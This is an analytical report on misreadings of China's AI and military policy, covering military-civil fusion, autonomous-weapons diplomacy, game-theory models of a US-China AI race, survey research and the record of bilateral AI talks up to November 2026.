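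An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. The official pointed to more than 150 mentions of the company in purchasing records. Unless those records name DeepSeek as a supplier, they show only that the army uses its models. The American government may have better evidence that it has not published.

Once a developer publishes a model, the Chinese military can use its basic abilities whether or not the developer approves. A cooperative developer could provide much more, such as early access to unreleased models, engineers to adapt them, and help when they fail. This cooperation matters most for the best models, because companies are more likely to keep those private.

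### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The best-known official claim about links between Chinese companies and the military is a list that the Pentagon publishes at the request of Congress. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expanded the list from about 130 entities to 188 on 8 June 2026, adding Alibaba, Baidu, the car maker BYD and the robot maker Unitree.

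Congress asked the Pentagon to list companies that contribute to China's defence industry as well as those that the army owns or runs, although the list's title suggests only the latter. The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because they are affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It said it listed Unitree because the company had "knowingly received assistance" through a government scheme for innovative small and medium-sized firms. Neither reason refers to a sale to the army, but both follow the wording of the law, which counts such ties as contributions to military-civil fusion.

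The industry ministry isn't purely civilian, since it oversees seven universities that do a lot of research for the army. But it also sets industrial policy for the whole technology sector, so a large Chinese technology company could hardly avoid dealing with it. The listing adds little to what analysts already knew about Alibaba.

There are more specific grounds for suspicion. Kania and Laskai noted in 2021 that Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres meant for military-civil fusion, and that Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group that reportedly worked on AI for military command. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the accusation, and Alibaba denied it.

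Alibaba and Baidu also rejected the Pentagon's label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). Later in June, Alibaba sued, arguing that its listing had "no basis in fact or law" (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). In October, it won a ruling that the government could not refuse contracts to companies merely because they used lobbyists who also worked for Alibaba, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

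The list bars companies from Pentagon contracts but does not stop them doing other business in the United States. From 2027 the restrictions are also expected to cover their products when the Pentagon buys them through other suppliers. American sanctions do not apply to the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the CSET study. Listing a well-known company is easier than tracing a few hundred small ones, and Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, sees momentum in Washington towards a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy", as quoted in CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI*.

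### Whether China backs a ban on autonomous weapons

In April 2018, a Chinese diplomat in Geneva supported a ban on the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but China's proposal did not cover developing or producing them. This led to a more reassuring misreading, that China wants to ban autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a person choosing each one). Campaigners added China to their list of countries calling for a ban, though they noted the proposal's limits.

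The proposal was even narrower than that. In a position paper the same month, China gave five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected.

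A second paper, in 2022, used much the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called other autonomous weapons "acceptable", even highly autonomous ones, as long as people could suspend them at any time and they complied with the laws of war.

A hundred drones that search an area, identify tanks and attack them without human approval would fall outside China's definition of autonomous weapons if an operator could call them off. They might also fall outside it because they distinguish tanks from ambulances. The definition covers only weapons that kill indiscriminately and can't be stopped, which the laws of war would already forbid and few commanders would want.

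China's purchasing records are consistent with this reading. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won a PLA contract for a model that lets swarms of underwater drones reorganise their mission. American policy also allows autonomous weapons, subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Chinese diplomats have been cautious in other forums too. China abstained when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse a non-binding document on military AI that about 60 countries supported.

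The most recent test was a conference in Geneva in November 2026 on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, lists China among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol to the convention. Russia led the objections, and the United States was reluctant to accept binding rules. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so the conference settled for a mandate to draw up an instrument that may not be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to American and Russian opposition.

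The reports therefore don't support the claim that Beijing blocked the talks. But "support or willingness" could mean anything from campaigning for a protocol to not opposing it, and China was not one of the seven countries leading the campaign. A protocol based on the Chinese definition would require the PLA to give up almost nothing. China's position would look quite different if it accepted limits on weapons that choose their own targets but that a commander can switch off.

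### What Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included this in their own summaries of the meeting, so what the leaders said was not in dispute.

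The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the systems that inform it, such as software that searches satellite data for missile launches or recommends a response. It also omits conventional weapons, does not define human control, and includes no means of checking compliance. It repeated existing US policy, since the Pentagon had promised in 2022 to keep a person involved in such decisions. It was more informative about China, which had been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with Washington at all.

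Two years later President Trump and Xi appeared to go further. After the two met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A longer quotation in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) is less sweeping. In it, Bessent said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which could leave out a single drone attacking a single vehicle. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

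The day before Bessent spoke, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had issued a declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, point out that the declaration set no date for the talks and made no arms control commitments.

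### What these errors do to estimates of military risk

An analyst who believes that every Chinese lab works for the PLA will assume that the PLA's AI is as good as the best Chinese model. This is partly true for models with published weights, since the PLA can download them the day they come out. But to use a model, a unit also needs secure computers, military data, testing, and officers who trust the results. Benchmark scores don't measure these, so the analyst will probably expect useful military systems too early.

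The same belief makes it harder to see where the risk is. An American university that relies on famous names to screen partners might turn down a project with Alibaba and accept one with a little-known institute that has several PLA contracts. A chip exporter could similarly overlook the risk of selling to a small drone company in Sichuan.

A few hundred capable suppliers may be all the PLA needs, and it can use published models without working with their developers. It would therefore also be a mistake to treat the PLA as cut off from civilian AI because only 2 percent of companies worked with it in 2019.

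Believing that China backs a ban on autonomous weapons leads analysts to leave weapons that the PLA is free to build out of their assessments. An estimate of how a war over Taiwan might go could then leave out most of the drones that matter, because an army that expects jamming has good reason to want drones that keep working after they lose contact with their operators. Analysts may also expect a future treaty to limit these weapons, but a treaty on China's terms would not.

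Reading too much into the 2024 nuclear statement has a similar effect on estimates of the risk of accidental nuclear war. An analyst might set the risk from AI close to zero because a person will always make the final decision. But that person may have only minutes to respond to a warning. If an AI system has mistaken something harmless for a missile launch, a president could order a counterattack without violating the statement.

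## How an error about China changes a risk estimate

A mistake about Chinese weapons changes an analyst's view of what China can do, but a mistake about Beijing's intentions can do more damage because it may change what Washington does, and Beijing may then react. A simple game-theory model shows how large a misreading has to be before it changes a decision, and when it makes no difference. The model's numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a race is.

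### A game for two governments

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race for the most powerful AI or to hold back, for example by developing it more slowly and testing it more. Neither knows what the other is choosing. The table shows the payoffs to one government, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

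Both governments do best if both show restraint. A government that races alone gains a lead but runs a greater risk of an accident, so its payoff is 3 rather than 4. One that shows restraint while the other races falls behind and gets nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter would prefer a share of the stag, but will leave to catch a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay.

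Let *p* be the chance that the rival is racing. The average payoffs are:

- restraint: 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 4 − 4*p*
- racing: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 3 − *p*

Restraint pays if 4 − 4*p* is greater than 3 − *p*, which means that *p* has to be below 1/3.

This threshold follows from how much a government loses by each possible mistake. If it wrongly trusts a racing rival, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. If it wrongly races against a restrained rival, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. Because the first loss is twice as large, restraint makes sense only if the rival is more than twice as likely to be restrained as to be racing. A government that was 60 percent sure of China's restraint should still race, so people can favour racing without believing that China is probably doing so.

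### One misread text

An American analyst estimates a 25 percent chance that China is racing, or odds of 1 to 3. When a new Chinese policy document comes out, the analyst updates the estimate by multiplying those odds by how many times more likely a racing government is to publish such a document than a restrained government is.

A clause about exploring paths to AGI, like the one in the 15th Five-Year Plan, should get a number only slightly above 1, because a government interested mainly in growth might also write it. If the right number is 1.2, the odds become 1.2 to 3, or about 29 percent. Now suppose an analyst reads a headline that describes the clause as a declared national goal, and so treats it as 3 times as likely to come from a racing government as from one that isn't racing. The odds become 3 to 3, or 50 percent.

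| | Chance that China is racing | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 25% | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Read correctly (1.2) | 29% | 2.86 | 2.71 |
| Misread (3) | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |

Any number above 1.5 would have changed the decision, so even a moderate exaggeration would have been enough. Repetition can have the same effect. If three think tanks report the same clause and the analyst counts each report as new evidence worth 1.2, the estimate rises to 37 percent.

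The misreading changes the decision only for analysts whose initial estimate is between about 14 and 29 percent. Someone who began at 10 percent would reach 25 percent and still favour restraint, and someone who began at 60 percent would favour racing regardless of the document. The reassuring error makes the estimate too low. An analyst who dismisses strong evidence of a race as routine reaches only 29 percent instead of 50, and recommends restraint when racing would be the better choice.

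In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis suggested that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. That tendency would lead analysts to overestimate the risk from China. But Jervis also discussed Britain in the 1930s, which knew that expansionist states existed but failed to see that Hitler's Germany was one. Analysts can use a general tendency to decide what to check for, but not to determine whether a particular estimate is too high.

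Another source of error is *mirror imaging*, or assuming that another government thinks like one's own and wants the same things. In the game, the analyst fills in the rival's payoffs by copying their own, which requires no evidence about China. An American official who expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world may assume that Chinese leaders expect this too and so must be racing. A safety researcher who fears loss of control may assume that Beijing fears it just as much.

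*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reviews psychological research suggesting that Americans are especially prone to this kind of projection, while East Asians adopt other people's viewpoints more flexibly. Much of the research compares broad populations, so it is weak evidence about how a trained China analyst reads a party document. Abbe also uses "mirror imaging" in an older sense. In 1961 the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who had travelled in the Soviet Union and spoke some Russian, reported that the Soviet picture of America was "curiously similar" to the American picture of the Soviet Union, with each side seeing the other as the aggressor.

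### How the rival's reaction makes the error come true

Suppose China is restraining itself, has the same payoffs as the United States, and also starts with a 25 percent estimate that its rival is racing. The United States misreads the document and begins to race. Chinese analysts see bigger data centres and weaker safety rules. If they judge these slightly more than 1.5 times as likely from a racing America as from a restrained one, their estimate rises above one third. Beijing then races too, and both countries get 2 instead of 4. The American analyst can now cite a real Chinese race as proof that the original reading was right.

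This is a version of the *security dilemma*, which Yoder and Haynes define as states with benign intentions ending up in conflict because of misplaced distrust. In a 1976 book quoted by the NonZero Newsletter, Jervis wrote that states seeking to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They get too much because they can now also attack, and too little because their neighbours feel threatened and respond. Spiral theory holds that many conflicts grow in this way, and it recommends reassuring a frightened rival. Deterrence theory recommends firmness, because an expansionist rival will take advantage of restraint. Each recommendation is sensible for the kind of rival it assumes, so the choice between them depends heavily on *p*.

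A government that expects its rival to react should be more reluctant to race. If a restrained rival will always answer racing with racing, then racing has a payoff of 2 whatever the rival had planned. Restraint still has an expected payoff of 4 − 4*p*, so it is the better choice for any *p* below 50 percent. An analyst who misreads the document puts *p* at exactly 50 percent, where the two choices have equal payoffs. This calculation assumes that the rival notices and catches up before a head start gives any advantage. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive will reject that assumption.

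Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the spiral argument to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that China is racing now but think it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. They also point out that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips. Chinese analysts therefore also face a rival whose intentions are ambiguous.

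They doubt that a race has begun partly because neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 are a modest step in that direction, though there is no public evidence that American talk of a race caused them.

### When racing always pays

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing brings 5 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*, or 5 − 3*p*, while restraint still brings 4 − 4*p*. Racing is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every possible *p*. The game is now a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both governments race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 that mutual restraint would bring.

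In this version, misreading a Chinese document can't change the decision, because an analyst should race whether they are certain that China will show restraint or certain that it won't. Better translation and China expertise would improve the estimate of *p* without affecting policy.

A small change in how large a government believes the prize to be can matter. If the lone racer gets 3.5, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is below 20 percent, so a government that starts with an estimate of 25 percent will race even if it has misread nothing about China. The dominance doctrine, which holds that the winner gains a lasting advantage, can therefore do as much to start a race as a false claim about Beijing. The doctrine is mostly a claim about technology, which specialists on China are in no position to correct.

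*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by how hostile the two are. Safety work that slows a country down therefore lowers its security regardless of what the rival does. This follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for an accident that harms both sides.

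Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do include that harm. In their model, two countries choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The stable outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, how certain they are that superintelligence is possible, and the cost they attach to losing control:

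- In "Trust", both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race, as in the stag hunt.
- In "Preemption", both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause because the possible catastrophe outweighs any prize.

The harm from losing control is whatever each government believes it to be. An analyst who thinks Chinese AI safety is only censorship will assume that Beijing considers this harm small, and will expect Preemption or Subversion when the real situation may be Trust. An analyst who takes Xi's remarks on loss of control as proof that he shares Western fears could make the opposite mistake and expect Safe Harmony.

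The 15 percent figure is a loose reading of surveys of AI researchers. Two members of the team also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. But the general result doesn't depend on either. In the stag hunt above, lowering the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 raises the threshold for restraint from a third to a half.

### Why better information can raise the danger

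*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing more about each other does not always make governments safer. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

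*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team doesn't care who wins. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
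| Five teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to reduce safety that far.

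The result applies to beliefs about capabilities, not intentions. The model gives no reason to think that correcting a false claim about Beijing's aims would be dangerous, but correcting a false belief that China is years behind could be. The shock of DeepSeek's R1 gave Americans a more accurate view of their lead, which under this model may have put them in more danger. Exaggerating Chinese progress would create the same pressure to cut corners without making anyone better informed.

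*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by adding luck, so the team with the highest score doesn't always win. In this version, full knowledge of rivals is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, openness is safer, partly because a country that knows it is far behind may stop competing. Whether Washington and Beijing should tell each other more about their AI therefore depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

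Their historical examples include the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned of its mistake, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The wrong estimate had helped to start an American missile programme that continued after the correction, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

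Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it, but they show that overestimating a rival can influence very important decisions.

### Five laboratories counted as one

In his 1968 article, Jervis also proposed that governments tend to see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Treating China as a single actor is an example, and it affects estimates of accidents as well as hostility.

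Suppose an analyst gives "the Chinese AI project" a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident over some period. If there are five laboratories, each with an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that all five avoid an accident is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 41 percent, roughly four times the analyst's figure.

That calculation assumes that the accidents are independent, and they may not be. Chinese laboratories read one another's papers and build on one another's published models, so several could share the same flaw. If all five always failed together, the chance would be 10 percent again. If each laboratory were as risky as the imagined single project, the true figure would probably lie in between.

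More competitors may also make each laboratory less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, yet going from two teams to five, with enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, raises the probability of disaster from zero to 60 percent even when nobody knows any team's capability. But extra teams make a disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks.

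An analyst who treats China as a single, disciplined actor will probably overestimate its ability to race in secret and underestimate its chance of an accident. They may also expect too much from an agreement, because a promise of restraint from Beijing reduces the accident risk only if Beijing can get five competing companies to comply. The same reasoning applies to the United States, though few Western analysts would treat its laboratories as a single actor.

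### Two scenarios that assume a Chinese race

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, have probably done more than any academic model to shape how people imagine a race with China. Events since then allow a partial test of their assumptions.

Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese state to mobilise once it understood what was at stake, and to catch up by building enormous computing clusters and stealing American research. Chinese laboratories have come within months of the best American models on the market without a unified state project or a very large cluster devoted to one. Aschenbrenner was right to take Chinese competition seriously, but the laboratories needed less state help than he expected. He gave no date for the mobilisation, so that prediction could still come true.

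The essay's plan for dealing with China is more doubtful. As Rendall and colleagues describe it, the United States would build a healthy lead, use part of it to make AI safe, and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. They object that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Beijing might not give in afterwards. The plan works only if China is determined enough to race but would still accept losing, and if the American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

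*AI 2027* gives a more specific scenario. In mid-2026, China's leader commits fully to AI, starts merging the country's AI research into one national effort, and directs most new chips to a single giant site. The leading Chinese company is then about six months behind its American rival. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the rival's best model.

The estimate of the gap has held up well. The mobilisation has not happened, as far as outsiders can tell, and the scenario's date for the theft has not yet arrived. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered the scenario as one plausible path, and most of their argument would still hold if the mobilisation came a year or two late.

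*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites *AI 2027* to show how stolen models can wipe out a safety advantage and how a faster race leaves less time for arms control. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, American leaders keep using an AI system they have reason to distrust, because China is only a couple of months behind. They become reckless because they know how small their lead is, which is very close to the result of Armstrong and colleagues. They could make the same decision even if China wanted only better factories, as long as they believed it was close and feared what would happen if it got ahead.

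### What researchers have measured

The calculations above show what an error about China could lead to. Most of the evidence on whether such errors have changed AI policy is indirect.

Politicians and companies use China as an argument. Abiri gives the example of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which never became law. Its supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But a politician who already dislikes regulation may mention China because it persuades people, so we can't know from public statements how that politician would have voted with a more accurate view of Beijing.

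In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Three times as many Americans said China was ahead as said the United States was, although many were unsure. Those who said China was ahead were mistaken about capability, since the best American models are still ahead.

Those Americans' beliefs about China don't seem to translate simply into support for racing to catch up. A survey from the same year, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that most voters would choose stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Unlike the players in the game, these voters don't seem to regard coming second as the worst outcome. They might answer differently if China actually took the lead.

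*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which predates ChatGPT, describes the survey experiment that comes closest to measuring this effect directly. The researchers showed Americans one of three short news articles, or none, then asked about military AI and cooperation with China. An article urging investment to stay ahead of China made little difference. One that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 percent. A similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of all humanity had little effect, so the wording or the speaker may have mattered as much as the argument.

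The experiment varied arguments about an arms race but not beliefs about China's intentions. The researchers also told everyone, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the results can't show the effect of that idea itself. Respondents also didn't treat military investment and cooperation as alternatives, as the game does. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, and many people wanted both.

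Other experiments suggest that correcting a false belief may be harder than creating one. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. They prompted people to consider things that might make the other country seem less threatening, such as trade, nuclear deterrence and the fact that each side alarms the other. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat.

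Asking people to imagine the other side's viewpoint does not reliably help. In an experiment in the United States and China, published in 2024, Ryan Brutger, Joshua Kertzer and Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong found that taking the other side's perspective can backfire when people already feel threatened. Abbe advises analysts to find out what the other side thinks, because imagining it may only reproduce their own fears. *The Damocles Delusion*, also based on experiments in both countries, finds that a sense of national power makes people see more threats. If this holds for AI, a large American lead might do little to calm American fears.

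Most of this research concerns ordinary citizens, but a few officials make the decisions that matter. They have advisers and intelligence reports, and they have careers to protect. *The Damocles Delusion* also draws on a survey of Russian elites and the writings of Cold War American officials, but neither concerns AI.

The claim that misreadings of Chinese AI policy make a race more likely is therefore a plausible inference from models, historical cases and experiments on related questions. Scholars have studied war for far longer, but in *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) still thought it impossible to reach definitive conclusions about the effect of misperception on war. He also noted that countries can fight while seeing each other accurately.

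Researchers could run a more direct test without much difficulty. They could give some officials an accurate translation of a Chinese policy clause and others an inaccurate version that has appeared in the Western press, then ask both groups how likely China is to be racing and what the United States should do. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much the error changed their estimates and whether it also changed their recommendations.

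## How misreadings have affected US-China talks on AI

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, but the two governments have discussed AI face to face several times since 2024. The meetings have produced little, in some cases because the governments wanted incompatible things even though they understood each other well enough. The best public evidence is each side's *readout*, its own published summary of a meeting. Governments choose what to put in a readout, so comparing the two is often more informative than reading either one alone.

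### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials had modest aims and wanted to compare how the two countries define "risk" and "safety", Han (2024) reported in the *South China Morning Post*. They expected no joint statement and ruled out cooperation on frontier research. *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2024), which announced the meeting for Beijing, listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" as topics. The last item left room to discuss American export controls on chips.

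A common explanation for the meeting's meager result is that the two sides sent mismatched delegations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make this argument in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They write that the United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

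The delegation lists only partly support this. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the CAC, the science and industry ministries and the economic planners among the Chinese participants, so the bodies that write China's AI rules took part. Chhabra and Center were policy officials themselves. Neither readout names the junior members, so outsiders can't count the engineers on either side. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but neither readout mentions military uses.

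The Chinese side's leadership is better evidence of a mismatch. According to the Chinese readout that Geopolitechs translated, one co-chair was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the head of the ministry's arms control department took that role when China held AI talks with Britain a year later. The same four Chinese agencies attended both meetings. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing treated Geneva mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety and misuse.

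An official whose job is managing relations with the United States will probably bring up the whole relationship, including chips. But the Americans had already ruled out joint technical work, so Beijing had little reason to put an engineer in charge.

The American readout said the US delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and did not mention export controls. The Chinese readout did not mention misuse, called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and recorded a protest against American policy. The official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), says the protest was against "restrictions and repression", while Geopolitechs gives the phrase as "restrictions and pressure".

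Better-matched delegations might have had a more useful conversation about testing models. They would not have settled the dispute over chips, because Beijing objected to the controls, Washington meant to keep them, and each understood the other's position. The lack of an agreement was also not a failure by the two governments' own standards. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research school RSIS, noted that both had kept expectations low.

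### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments agreed to a second round of talks, but it never took place under Biden. After Trump returned to office, Geopolitechs found Washington lukewarm about safety talks and more interested in negotiating over chips and computing power. This two-year gap is hard to blame on a misreading of any Chinese text. The race narrative may have contributed, since a government that expects the winner to take everything has less reason to discuss shared risks.

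MacCarthy and Schonander trace the change in mood to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would give the model only to selected organisations. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump had told Fox News that the two countries might want some guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

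Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals or terrorists. The Chinese spokesperson talked about development, governance and the welfare of the international community. These descriptions are compatible but would lead to different agendas, since a technical meeting about security could cover Bessent's, while Beijing's would lead more naturally to a discussion of who should write the world's rules.

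### Washington, September 2026

According to Quartz (2026), Reuters reported in July that the first official AI talks under Trump would take place before Xi's September visit to Washington, with Bessent leading the American team. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the party's most senior leaders, and feared a second mismatch.

The talks took place the weekend before the summit, as part of a round of trade consultations (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). American commentators had complained that trade intruded on the discussion in Geneva, but this time the US government itself put AI on the agenda of a trade meeting. This was a reasonable choice because Bessent had authority and an established relationship with his Chinese counterparts, but it made chips harder to keep out of the conversation. According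 to the state broadcaster CCTV, China's commerce ministry called these talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting Geneva.

At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though they used different names for the technology. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse.

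Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what one government would have to tell the other. The main reason seems to be that the two sides were in a hurry. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, that time had been very short and that the two sides had left specific questions for November.

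Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what those questions might be. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then need rules on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The article also calls for more countries to have a voice. It addresses the gaps that Berkowitz identified, though it is not an official negotiating position.

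### Whether the November dialogue took place

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen talks would cover testing methods and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, and that the two countries had to avoid misunderstandings. By then, the American and Chinese agendas overlapped more than they had before Geneva.

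On 16 November, at the start of the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the business outlet Yicai (2026).

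Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. There is no good public evidence that specialists met to discuss the questions left over from September.

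| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about Chinese misuse of AI; need for open lines of communication | UN as the main channel; protest against US restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent describes a protocol on non-state actors; no formal announcement by 19 May | Leaders agree to government talks on AI |
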